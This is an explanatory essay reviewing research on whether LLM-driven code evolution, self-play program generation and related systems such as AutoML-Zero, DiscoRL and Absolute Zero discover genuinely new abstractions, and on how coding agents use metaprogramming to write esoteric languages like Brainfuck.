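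Architectural changes were more likely than other edits to improve on the program they started from, but Pelleriti and colleagues do not list them among the types over-represented in new records or in the ancestry of the final winners. They list efficiency edits and hyperparameter tuning as over-represented in both.

Many edits also undid earlier ones. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines restored something that the same line of descent had deleted. One edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, and an edit to a descendant program soon changed it back. The paper's abstract describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the 30% also includes changes only to comments or spacing, and lines that returned with different numbers. The share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some of that rise would happen anyway, because deleted lines accumulate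 during a run and give new lines more to match.

In the most direct test of retuning, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs, left their structure alone and used a standard optimisation method to adjust up to eight numbers in each, with 24 evaluations per program. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. In 15 cases, the team compared the tuned program with the best one from the complete run, and the tuned program did at least as well in 13. In one run, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while a tuned program from partway through reached 0.886.

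This is strong evidence that tuning could replace much of the later part of these runs. It shows less about the earlier part, because evolution had already produced the structure that the optimiser was tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest that runs change structure early and refine the numbers later.

They also reran the prompts behind 36 record-breaking programs, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score, so it would be a mistake to treat a winning program as a unique invention.

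Some gains disappeared on new data. The contest problems have public tests, which guide the search, and private tests, which determine the final ranking. Of 30 runs that the team scored on both, nine improved on both, nine improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and 12 did not change on the private tests. Six of the nine losses were small, but one was 1,610 rating points. Such overfitting can happen even when the program doesn't exploit a flaw in the evaluator.

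### Two simple samplers at $20 a problem

The other half of the sceptical claim is that people set the limits of the search before it begins. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* by giving different methods the same $20 budget for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system designed to need relatively few samples, with two much simpler methods. ShinkaEvolve rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones and shifts work towards whichever language models are doing well. The first simple method asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second generates 20 programs, puts three that ran successfully into the next prompt, and repeats this for ten rounds before starting again. It picks the three at random,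 regardless of score.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. The method with rounds did so on six, and it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on four. However, the team had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a difference on any single problem could be luck.

They then changed one of the problems. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the same function as a mixture of waves. For each of the two, mathematicians measure the distance from zero beyond which it is never negative. The product of the two distances can't be arbitrarily small, and the task is to find a function that makes it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve's version built the function from four fixed curves. Because the function had to equal zero at zero, the amounts of three curves determined the amount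 of the fourth, so a program only had to supply three numbers. Every method lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 and no further.

Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight curves and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. Every method then reached 0.3482 on the same budget. This human change to the formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as the search had improved it within the old formulation. In a packing problem, the team made the search space smaller by limiting the radius of the circles, and all three methods did worse, stopping at 2.514 compared with more than 2.63 without the limit.

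People can also affect the result through the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles suggests putting larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plainer prompt. The same hints made both simple samplers slightly worse, so hints that help one system may not help another.

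Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict a result, write code and explain any discrepancy. It wrote a program for finding patterns in DNA that scored higher than a standard tool and ran 11 times faster. Smith then removed parts of the procedure to see which mattered. Seven of ten versions did no better than picking the best of several independent attempts by the same model. A minimal loop that showed the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt did best.

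Smith concludes that such agents sample and remix what the model learned in training. The scores don't establish this, because two methods can do equally well even if neither method's programs were in the training data. Smith also tested only one problem. The experiment is better evidence against the value of elaborate procedures than against a model's ability to write something new.

### How far the sceptical case goes

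One reply is that the budgets were small. FunSearch used around a million samples, while the EvoTrace runs had 100 iterations each. The mathematical runs typically found their best program about three-quarters of the way through, so some might have improved with more iterations. One of the $20 problems asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both samplers reached 438, well short of AlphaEvolve's 593 and the 592 that people had reached before it.

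Gideoni and colleagues answer that $20 is at or above the usual budget for such comparisons. They also cite later work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But in FunSearch's own tests, repeated sampling from the initial prompt failed even with a much larger number of programs. Those tests used Codey, a much weaker model, and evolution may have mattered more when a single attempt was rarely any good. The problems were different too, so the comparison can't show whether the weaker model explains the result.

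Newer models could also change the results. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5, and the EvoTrace runs used models that are now behind the best. A stronger model might make useful structural changes more often, or it might find a good structure on its first attempt, leaving less for evolution to improve. The 13 of 15 figure applies to the models and tasks tested and is not a limit on the method.

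The evidence now covers more kinds of task, which partly answers the complaint that it came from too few domains. The simple-baselines study also includes data-science competitions, the design of agents that answer maths questions, and the ten contest problems that EvoTrace uses. Both samplers beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of those ten problems. But all these tasks have quick automatic scores, and few of them would give a program a higher score for being useful elsewhere.

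The best reply is that structural edits did occur, and that how much people control the search space depends partly on how they write the evaluator. In the uncertainty problem, the evaluator accepted only three coefficients. If it had accepted any suitable function, a program could have tried eight curves without anyone reformulating the problem. Code evolution doesn't require such a narrow search space, though the broader evaluator would be harder to write because it would have to verify where an arbitrary function stops being negative.

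The sceptics are therefore right about most of what these studies measured, but the studies don't show that code evolution can't produce an abstraction, because the researchers weren't looking for one.

### Looking for an abstraction in the traces

Many new abstractions would count as refactoring, one of the nine edit types, because it includes moving repeated code into a separate function. Refactoring by definition leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so a score based on behaviour can't reward it directly. Pelleriti and colleagues show one refactoring that raised a score by 9,248, but it moved a definition above the code that used it, so the earlier version presumably failed to compile.

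FunSearch favors shorter programs, which gives some advantage to a function that replaces repeated code. This is a weak version of the description-length score used in library learning, but it applies to one program at a time. If a function shortened the programs for 50 different tasks by two lines each, only the two lines saved in a single program would count toward that program's score.

*SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to tracking ideas across programs. It has the language model describe its strategy in words before writing each program. It then groups programs with similar descriptions, which helps it recognise the same idea in different code and move away from ideas that have stopped improving. When it provides earlier programs as inspiration, it shows the model only their descriptions and scores. Luo and colleagues report an average improvement of 20.6% on four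 computer-systems tasks over the same evolutionary systems without these additions.

A strategy of this kind can pass from one program to another, but it isn't yet an abstraction, because no program can call it. Two programs with the same description may share no code, and the model may have described its code inaccurately. The descriptions would still be useful for finding candidate abstractions.

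Suppose a run on circle packing produced a function, `settle(points, rule)`, that moves points around until they satisfy a given rule. To count as an abstraction the run discovered, the function would have to be absent from the seed, the earlier prompts and any imported library, as confirmed by the trace. Later programs would also have to call it with different rules, and at least some of them should solve other problems, such as spacing points out inside a triangle.

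Even that could be misleading, because the model might have known the function from its training data and written it separately each time. Researchers could check this by asking the same model to solve the second problem many times without showing it `settle`. If it often wrote an equivalent function, the run had not discovered it. If it rarely did, they could add the function to the prompt in half of a new set of runs and compare the two halves at equal cost. They would also need to tune the numbers in the programs without `settle`, since Pelleriti and colleagues found that tuning alone could account for so much. All the programs should be scored on tests the search had not seen.

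EvoReplay has most of the tools for these experiments, including tools for removing parts of a program and changing the prompt's contents. A compressor such as Stitch could supply candidate abstractions by looking for shared structure in programs from runs on different tasks. If it found any, people who work on those problems would have to say whether they had seen them before.

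## What learning without human-written code means

When a language model writes an unfamiliar function, it may be recalling one from its training data. A system that has never seen human code can't do that, so an abstraction it found would be better evidence of discovery. The system might also lack human habits, which would make it more likely to write programs that people would not. But researchers have used "from scratch" and "zero data" to describe systems that receive very different kinds of human help.

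### Five kinds of human input

Training code consists of human-written programs that a network learns to imitate. The language and its primitives determine which programs are possible and which of them are short. Tasks determine what the programs are for, and the evaluator or reward determines which ones score well. Hyperparameters are settings that people fix before a run, such as the mutation rate or how much a network changes at each step. Researchers usually choose them by comparing results, so the data they use for the comparison has some influence on the system.

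DreamCoder's Lisp run had no training code, but people supplied its primitives and all 20 tasks. Five other systems use different combinations of these inputs. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved machine-learning algorithms out of simple mathematical operations. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) let random programs overwrite one another with no task to solve. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) presents DiscoRL, a learned rule for training game-playing agents. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model generate its own programming exercises. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trained two networks from random weights.

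| System | Training code | Language and primitives | Tasks | Evaluator or reward | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | None | 65 school-level operations in a fixed three-part frame | Telling two kinds of image apart | Accuracy on examples kept back from training | Mostly from small trials or earlier work |
| Computational Life | None | Ten instructions, two of which copy a byte | None | None | Program length, number of programs, mutation rate, time limit |
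| DiscoRL | None | No programming language; a neural network computes the rule | Video games and similar environments | The agents' performance | Settings for the networks and their training |
| Absolute Zero | Whatever its pretrained language model learned from | Python | The model's own, in three formats that people chose | Python checks answers; people wrote the reward formula | Settings for training, including penalties for badly formatted answers |
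| Self-play pretraining | None | Eight Brainfuck instructions and ten macros | The generator's own programs | A formula that people chose after trying several | Tuned on web text and DNA |

Every system has some human input. The full titles of the papers on Absolute Zero and self-play pretraining both include "zero data", but the phrase means no human-written exercises for Absolute Zero and no natural training data of any kind for self-play pretraining.

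### Absolute Zero's pretrained start

Zhao and colleagues started with language models such as Qwen-Coder, which had already learned to program from human-written text and code. They then trained these models further without the questions and answers that people usually supply at that stage.

In each exercise, the model has to work out a program, its input or its output from the other two. In the list language, it might have to predict what `sort, tail, reverse` returns for [4, 1, 3], find an input for which that program returns [4, 3], or write the program from example inputs and outputs. Python runs the code to find the right answer and check the model's.

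The same model proposes the exercises and solves them. It gets no reward for proposing an exercise it always solves or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is one minus its success rate, so an exercise it solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves in seven earns 0.125. This favours exercises it can only just solve.

The training improved coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The system also beat earlier models trained on human-written exercises by an average of 1.8 points. But the human code in the coder models' earlier training seems to have mattered. In mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter coder model started 3.6 points behind its general-purpose counterpart and finished 0.7 points ahead, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that coding ability amplifies the later gains. The model also kept human habits, such as writing its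 plan in comments between lines of code. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what a system would write if it had never seen a human program.

### A generator and a learner

Cowsik and colleagues removed the pretrained model. In their system, a generator writes programs, a simple machine runs them, and a learner is trained to predict the bytes they output. The generator and the learner are both transformers, the design used for language models. The learner receives only the programs' output, not their code.

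The language is a version of Brainfuck, which is known for being tiny and hard to use. The machine has a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a head that points at one of them. Two instructions move the head left and right, two add and subtract 1, two mark the start and end of a loop, one reads a random byte, and one outputs the current cell. Adding 1 to 255 gives 0, and a loop repeats until the head is on a zero. Every sequence of instructions is a valid program, so even an untrained generator produces code that runs.

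For example, the program `+[.++]` outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on until it reaches a limit on its output or running time. The first `+` changes the cell from 0 to 1, and the loop then repeatedly outputs the number and adds 2. The loop doesn't end on its own because adding 2 to an odd number never gives 0.

With unlimited time and memory, these eight instructions could express any computation, so researchers can use them to define a universal prior, which gives every program some probability and shorter programs more. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964 as a basis for prediction. Every program that could have produced the data so far gets a weight, 2^−p for a program of p bits, and the prediction is whatever the heavily weighted programs produce next. Nobody can do the full calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever finish. But programs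 are easy to draw from the prior by picking symbols at random until an end marker comes up.

Cowsik and colleagues' version has 19 symbols (the eight instructions, ten macros and the end marker). A program of ℓ symbols, including the end marker, has probability 19^−ℓ. `+[.++]` has seven symbols, so it comes up about once in 894 million draws. Many other programs output arithmetic sequences, and the team found 1,526 of them among 164 million random programs.

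### Rewarding what extends earlier learning

The generator starts close to this prior, and training shifts it towards programs whose output helps the learner improve. The team first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict. The trouble is that random bytes are very hard to predict and there is nothing in them to learn. The reward they settled on for a program with output y is

r = |⟨∇L(y; θ_e), P_e ⊙ (θ_⌊e/2⌋ − θ_e)⟩|

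Here e is the current round number and θ_e is the learner's weights in that round. The gradient ∇L(y; θ_e) measures how the learner's error on y would change with each weight. The difference θ_⌊e/2⌋ − θ_e is how much the weights have changed since the halfway point of training so far. P_e rescales each weight's change according to the step size the training procedure uses for it, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The angle brackets multiply matching entries and add the results.

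Suppose the learner had only two weights, and that since the halfway point the first had changed by 3 and the second had not changed. If we leave out P_e, an output with gradient (2, 0) would get a reward of 6. An output with gradient (0, 5) would get no reward, despite its larger gradient, because it affects only the weight that has not changed. An output the learner already predicts well might have gradient (0.1, 0) and get a reward of 0.3. The reward is therefore highest for programs that are not yet easy to predict but build on what the learner has been learning.

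In each round, the learner takes one training step on the outputs and the generator takes one based on the rewards. The batch also includes programs from earlier rounds and slightly altered copies of programs that earned rewards.

Cowsik and colleagues chose the reward after trying several at small scale, and it made a large difference. They measured error in bits per byte, where guessing with no knowledge scores 8. After self-play, models with a million parameters scored 5.34 on web text they had never seen. The error rose to 5.96 when the team shuffled the rewards among the programs. It rose to 7.75 when they replaced the generator with random programs, which suggests that access to every possible program helped little without learning which ones to run.

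### Fibonacci numbers and ten macros

The generator began to write programs that produced familiar mathematical sequences. The team searched for five families, all computed modulo 256. Arithmetic sequences were present from the start, geometric ones had appeared by round 256, and Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic ones had appeared by round 512.

At the same rate of 1,024 programs a round, random sampling would take about 105 rounds on average to produce an arithmetic sequence. None of the 164 million randomly sampled programs belonged to the other four families, so we can say with 95% confidence that each family would take over 53,000 rounds on average. The team saved self-play programs only once every 256 rounds, so the generator may have found some of these sequences earlier than reported.

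Both methods got a head start from macros, single symbols that stand for instruction sequences common in human-written Brainfuck. Cowsik and colleagues added them because they seemed to make self-play more efficient in early trials. The macro `L` clears a cell and adds three times its value to the cell on the right. The generator's program `+[.L>]` applies it repeatedly to output 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. In plain Brainfuck, the program would be `+[.[->+++<]>]`, which has 13 instructions instead of 6. It is about 26,000 times more probable under the prior with macros than under the same kind of prior without them. So although a universal prior gives every program some probability, the people who choose the primitives still decide which programs are likely.

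The Fibonacci program, `,[[.C>.C>]`, depends on the macro `C`, which clears a cell and adds its value to each of the next two cells. As the program moves along the row, each cell receives the sum of the two numbers before it, which is the Fibonacci rule. (The machine ignores the unmatched opening bracket.) Cowsik and colleagues' examples for quadratic and cubic sequences also use macros.

Self-play and random sampling both had the macros, so the macros can't explain why self-play was so much faster. They do show that people had already found and named the main step in the Fibonacci program. The generator could combine the ten macros but could not define new ones. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that larger models may need a more expressive language, in which reusable abstractions develop alongside the generator, but leave this to future work.

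### Transfer to natural data

The team tested the learners on web text, images, speech, melodies, DNA, source code and formal proofs, all stored as bytes, without training them on any of it. The error fell steadily as self-play used more computing, following the curve E + A × C^−α, where C is the amount of computing and E is the lowest error the curve approaches. The rates of improvement, α, were broadly similar to those in published studies of models trained directly on such data. On web text, α was 0.123, compared with 0.048 to 0.099 in two earlier studies. E has to be higher for self-play than for direct training, because self-play cannot teach a model facts about the world.

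Models trained on random draws from the universal prior improved much more slowly. A third method trained models on strings from random grammars, whose nested structure resembles that of language. It did better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

The learner could also infer some rules from examples without any change to its weights. After enough examples, it reversed strings almost perfectly. When adding two bytes, it first copied earlier numbers. After about four examples it got the lower half of each sum right, and after about eight it got the upper half right.

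Natural data still had a small role. Cowsik and colleagues used average error on web text and DNA to choose four main settings, including the learning rate and batch size, which they acknowledge as limited leakage. This description is fair because four settings can't hold much information about English, and the learners also improved on images, speech and music, which the team did not use for tuning. "Zero data" is accurate if it means that no natural data directly changed the weights.

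These results are good evidence that a system can learn generally useful regularities from programs it wrote itself. But the regularities are in the learner's weights, and the learner's success does not show that the generator's programs contain anything a programmer would want to reuse. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the smallest coder model in the Absolute Zero comparison.

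### Backpropagation from school mathematics

AutoML-Zero searched for complete machine-learning algorithms, a more ambitious target than number sequences. Real and colleagues limited the primitives to operations typically learned by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. They left out derivatives and every concept specific to machine learning. They also gave each program three parts: `Setup` prepares the memory, `Predict` makes a prediction, and `Learn` changes the memory once the right answer is available.

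The evolutionary search rediscovered backpropagation in a simplified version of this set-up. The data came from neural networks with random weights, the search could use only operations that such a network needs, and each part of the program had the same number of instructions as in a known solution. With one data set, the search produced a program with the correct weights written in. With 100 data sets that each needed different weights, it produced code that learned them by backpropagation. The code works for one kind of two-layer network, so it is not a general function like `grad`.

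In the main experiments, programs started empty and could use a much wider range of operations. The search repeatedly picked ten programs at random, copied the best one, usually with a random change, and removed the oldest program in the population. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer neural network. After tuning, the best evolved program classified 84.06% of full-size test images correctly, compared with 82.22% for the hand-designed network.

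That program added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, rescaled its gradients and accumulated its weights during training. Real and colleagues recognised these techniques from earlier research and wrote that the system can discover "commonly used algorithms from scratch".

Real and colleagues found one stranger technique in runs where programs started with the rediscovered network and had to distinguish ten kinds of image. In 24 of 30 runs, the evolved programs calculated the learning rate from the average of the network's weights. None of the 30 control runs did this, and the researchers did not know why. They did not claim that the technique was new, but it is the best candidate in their results for one that humans had not devised.

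Real and colleagues acknowledge that their search space still reflects human choices. Programs processed one example at a time, which ruled out techniques that work on batches. They also had no loops or function calls, so evolution had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. Without function calls, a program could not define an abstraction and reuse it.

### Self-replicators in random code

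Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used no tasks or scores. They started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programs ran in a variant of Brainfuck that has instructions for copying a byte from one place to another. In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs, ran each pair as a single program and then separated the halves. Code and data shared memory, so programs could overwrite themselves and their partners.

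In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copy themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. One of them begins with `[[{.>]-]` and ends with the same characters in reverse. Its loop moves the write head back one place, copies a byte and moves the read head forward, so the copy comes out backwards. Because the program is a palindrome, the backwards copy is identical to the original.

The team concluded that self-replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. Removing random mutations did not make self-replicators rarer. They took over within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so they could rarely have been present from the start.

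Two members of the team later helped to revise that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that can detect a self-replicator before it spreads. The soup went through about 5 million programs before the first one appeared, while uniform random sampling took 29 million. But when the sampler drew an instruction half the time, it took only 450,000. Drawing the number 64 more often as well, which helps to line up the two heads, reduced this to 94,000. That is about 53 times fewer than the soup needed. (Knierim and colleagues say 25 times, which is the ratio if each interaction between two programs counts as one.)

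Self-replicators therefore needed programs to interact in order to spread, but not in order to appear. Knierim and colleagues also limited how many times copied pieces could combine into larger ones in the soup. Self-replicators still appeared, with only a modest delay under tight limits, so they did not have to form from smaller reusable parts.

The choice of language had a much larger effect. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and self-replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest self-replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, and none appeared by chance.

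Self-replicating programs were also already known. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how Koza found some by random search among Lisp programs and Ray wrote one by hand for Tierra, a simulation in which programs compete for memory and processor time. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter in Computational Life is fixed. A program in the soup could overwrite its neighbours but could not change what an instruction meant, so the soup could not add a concept to its own language, as Van Roy would require of a new paradigm.

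### DiscoRL's unnamed predictions

DiscoRL may have found something less familiar, though not in the form of a program. Reinforcement-learning agents usually follow an update rule that experts wrote as equations. The experts also decide what the agent should predict, such as the total reward it can expect after an action. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an earlier paper on learning such rules automatically, called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic concepts.

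Oh and colleagues had their agents make extra predictions to which nobody had assigned a meaning. A separate neural network, the meta-network, determined how the agents changed these predictions and their behaviour. The meta-network started with random weights. A large population of agents used it while playing different games, and the training procedure adjusted its weights to improve their performance. The team trained one version on 57 Atari games and used it to train agents on games it had not seen. They report that the resulting learning rule, DiscoRL, matched or beat the best existing rules on several benchmarks, and that it improved as they added more varied and complex games to its training.

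They also report that the extra predictions acquired "novel semantics". The predictions anticipated large rewards and how unpredictable the agent's later choices would be. Researchers already knew how to measure both, but nobody had programmed the meta-network to use them. These predictions are a stronger candidate for a new concept than AutoML-Zero's learning-rate rule because agents could use them in many different games. However, the learning rule that uses them consists of network weights, so a programmer can run the whole rule but can't call the new concept by itself or read in the code how it works.

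### From no human code to unfamiliar programs

Some people expect systems that learn without human-written code to write unfamiliar programs. They argue that models trained on human code write familiar programs because they imitate it, and that without that code, nothing would steer a system towards human solutions. On this view, the system would find unfamiliar solutions, some of which would contain new abstractions.

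The claim about imitation is plausible. It would explain the comments in Absolute Zero's programs and the well-known theorems in DreamProver's library.

But other human choices can still steer a system towards human solutions when it learns without human code. DreamCoder arrived at `fold` and AutoML-Zero at backpropagation without any human programs to imitate, but people had chosen AutoML-Zero's operations and fixed the program's length to suit a network trained that way. In self-play pretraining, the macro `C` performed most of the computation in the Fibonacci program. The systems might have found these solutions anyway because they are good ones, and rerunning self-play without the macros would help settle this for number sequences.

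Boden's definition of creativity requires an idea to be valuable as well as new. The only reasonable candidates from these five systems are AutoML-Zero's learning-rate rule and DiscoRL's predictions.

The training programs may contain other useful structures that nobody has noticed. Cowsik and colleagues counted only sequences from five families they chose in advance, so they would have missed any program that followed an unknown rule, however much the learner gained from it. They suggest removing particular structures from the training programs to see whether transfer gets worse. The same method could identify useful programs that match no known family, and people could then study them, as researchers have studied the concepts AlphaZero formed by learning chess without human games.

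The step from unfamiliar programs to new abstractions is the weakest, because most of these systems had no way to make an abstraction. AutoML-Zero's language and Brainfuck lack functions, and DiscoRL does not write code. Absolute Zero could define functions in Python, but it had learned from human programs. DreamCoder could add functions to its language without human programs, but people had to give it tasks.

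None of these systems combined a random start, tasks it generated itself and a language that could grow, let alone at the scale of a modern language model. Scale could matter a lot, since Real and colleagues estimate that programs able to learn even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10^12. Absolute Zero's gains increased with model size, but its models were pretrained, so we can't infer from them how a system with a random start would scale.

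One way to try the combination would be to add library learning to self-play. Every few hundred rounds, a compressor could search the programs with the highest rewards for shared patterns and turn the best pattern into a new symbol. The reward depends only on a program's output, so a new symbol would not raise it directly. The symbol could still help by shortening useful programs, because training keeps the generator close to a prior that favours short programs. But as with `droplast`, each new symbol would make programs that don't use it less likely, so a pattern would be worth adding only if it shortened enough useful programs.

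## Whether a machine needs abstractions at all

Adding library learning to self-play would be worthwhile only if a machine benefited from a library. Some people expect that it wouldn't. They argue that programmers invented abstractions because people can keep only a few details in mind at once, and that machines don't have this limit. On this view, a capable machine would write long, low-level programs directly, and there would be no machine-made abstractions to discover.

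Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has made the best-known prediction of this kind. NDTV's *Elon Musk predicts coding will be obsolete* quotes him as saying that, perhaps by the end of 2026, people won't bother with coding because "the AI just creates the binary directly". A binary is a file of machine instructions that a processor runs. According to Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026), he expects AI to make programming languages and compilers unnecessary.

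Stephen Cass, an editor at IEEE Spectrum, comes closer to stating the premise about people when he says that high-level languages "are a tool for human beings". Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve* quotes the remark from an article in The New Stack. Cass wonders whether AI could write intermediate code, the form that a compiler produces before translating a program for a particular processor. He would not have it write machine code, because programs have to run on different processors, which is a reason for abstraction unrelated to human memory. He also suggests dividing these unreadable programs into modules and testing each one, so his version would keep some abstractions.

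engrlog's *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* replies to Musk's proposal by comparing it to undoing the invention of the compiler, which cut a month of hand coding to five minutes. But the compiler saved human labour, so the comparison doesn't show that a machine would need one.

### Thirty calls or five

Abstractions shorten searches, which would help even a machine with unlimited memory. Suppose a language has 10 primitives and a task needs a program of 30 primitive calls, so there are 10^30 possible sequences. If adding a library of 20 functions lets a program do the same task in 5 calls, each call has 30 choices and there are 30^5, or 24.3 million, sequences. A computer testing a million sequences a second would test them all in 24 seconds, but it would need about 3 × 10^16 years to test the sequences of 30 calls. The two searches would be the same size if the library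 grew until each call had a million choices.

The library makes some other searches longer. A task that needs only five primitive calls has 100,000 candidates without the library and 24.3 million with it. The system also has to find the 20 functions first, though DreamCoder's sorting program shows that this can be worthwhile.

Program length matters even to a language model, which doesn't test every sequence. If a model gets each call right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it writes 5 calls without a mistake 77% of the time, but 30 calls only 21% of the time. Its accuracy on library calls would have to fall to about 74% to cancel the shorter program's advantage. A shorter program also takes fewer tokens to write, although the model has to read the library first. These figures don't account for a model's frequent ability to run its code and correct it, so experiments are needed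 to determine how much abstractions help in practice.

### Writing Brainfuck through Python

The most direct evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them edit files and run programs. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on 80 short problems, such as sorting integers, in each of four esoteric languages. The agents could test their code as often as they liked and had three chances to submit a program that passed six hidden tests.

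The two strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote Python programs that printed Brainfuck instead of writing Brainfuck directly, although the prompt had not suggested it. For the task of adding two integers, Opus first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test.

A generator written in Python helps because Brainfuck has no names. To add one number to another, a Brainfuck program has to move the data pointer by exactly the right number of cells, and a small change to the memory layout can make later moves wrong. In Python, an agent can name the cells and write one function that works out the moves, then reuse it in other problems.

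When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, programs that output Brainfuck code, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Generators in JavaScript or Rust preserved most of the gain, so Python was not essential. However, the ban removed both functions and the chance to work in a familiar language, so it can't show which mattered more.

Another of their experiments separates the two better. The team gave three weaker agents either written advice on building a generator, or the advice plus a small library of functions taken mostly from Opus's work. The library could assign cells to variables and calculate with decimal numbers, but it contained no solved problems. The agents solved these numbers of Brainfuck problems out of 80:

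| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

All three agents were free to use Python in every version, so familiarity with Python can't explain why Sonnet went from 12 to 64. The functions caused the improvement, at least for agents able to combine them.

These results count against the premise that machines lack human limits. Current models can take in far more text than a person can remember, but they still seem to lose track of details in long low-level programs. The results also show that, even if the premise were true, it wouldn't follow that machines don't need abstractions. The Brainfuck that Opus submitted contained no functions, but the Python that generated it did. AI systems could likewise deliver only binaries and still rely on abstractions to write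 them.

The models may have picked up the habit of writing functions from the human code they were trained on. A system that started from random weights might work differently, and a stronger model might make few mistakes when writing Brainfuck directly.

### Scarce code and difficult languages

Models might also struggle with low-level languages because they have seen little code in them. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) earlier gave the same 80 problems to models without agent tools. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five esoteric languages.

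Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to scarce training code, but acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could establish this. They counted about 685,000 GitHub repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck, 125 as Whitespace (written in spaces, tabs and line breaks) and 86 as Befunge-98 (which lays instructions out on a grid). But these counts don't match the scores very well. Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace, yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved no problems in Whitespace.

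The amount of code available in a language explains the later results with agents even less well. GPT-5.4 went from solving no problems in Whitespace to solving all 80. All six agents did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck has 16 times as many repositories. Sonnet, for example, solved 80 problems in Whitespace and 12 in Brainfuck. This is probably because Whitespace has instructions for multiplying numbers and calling subroutines, which Brainfuck lacks. Once an agent can test its code, what the language provides may matter more than how often the model has seen it.

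Two other studies each hold one of these factors fixed. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares differently trained models on a single language, Form, which physicists use for algebra. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 4,633 verified examples of Form, beat a model with 756 billion by more than 20 percentage points. The larger model had a description of the syntax in its prompt, but according to the paper its training data contained no Form code. Scarcity of training examples can therefore make a large difference by itself.

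*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) varies the language instead. Its 420 training runs covered ten model sizes and used the same amounts of code in each of seven languages, including Python and Rust. Some languages were still harder to learn than others. The study included only high-level languages, and it measured how well the models predicted code, not whether they could write working programs.

A scarcity of training data is easier to overcome for machine code, because anyone can produce examples by compiling existing programs, as a Slashdot commenter pointed out. Even so, models in 2025 were unreliable at writing assembly, the readable form of machine code. When models translated a compiler's intermediate code into assembly in *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025), an improved method raised the share of correct translations from 44% to 64% for one type of processor and from 36% to 58% for another. *Exploring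 the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025) reports errors such as invalid registers and concludes that relying on general-purpose models alone had no practical value at that stage. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, found that language models did not outperform existing compilers.

Models may do much better when they work as agents, as GPT-5.4 did in Whitespace. Musk also claims, according to engrlog, that AI can produce more efficient binaries than any compiler. This is plausible for short programs, since Massalin's superoptimiser already beat a compiler in 1987. But a model trained on compiled programs would mostly learn to imitate compilers. To beat them on long programs, it would probably need a reward for speed and a reliable way to check that its programs were correct.

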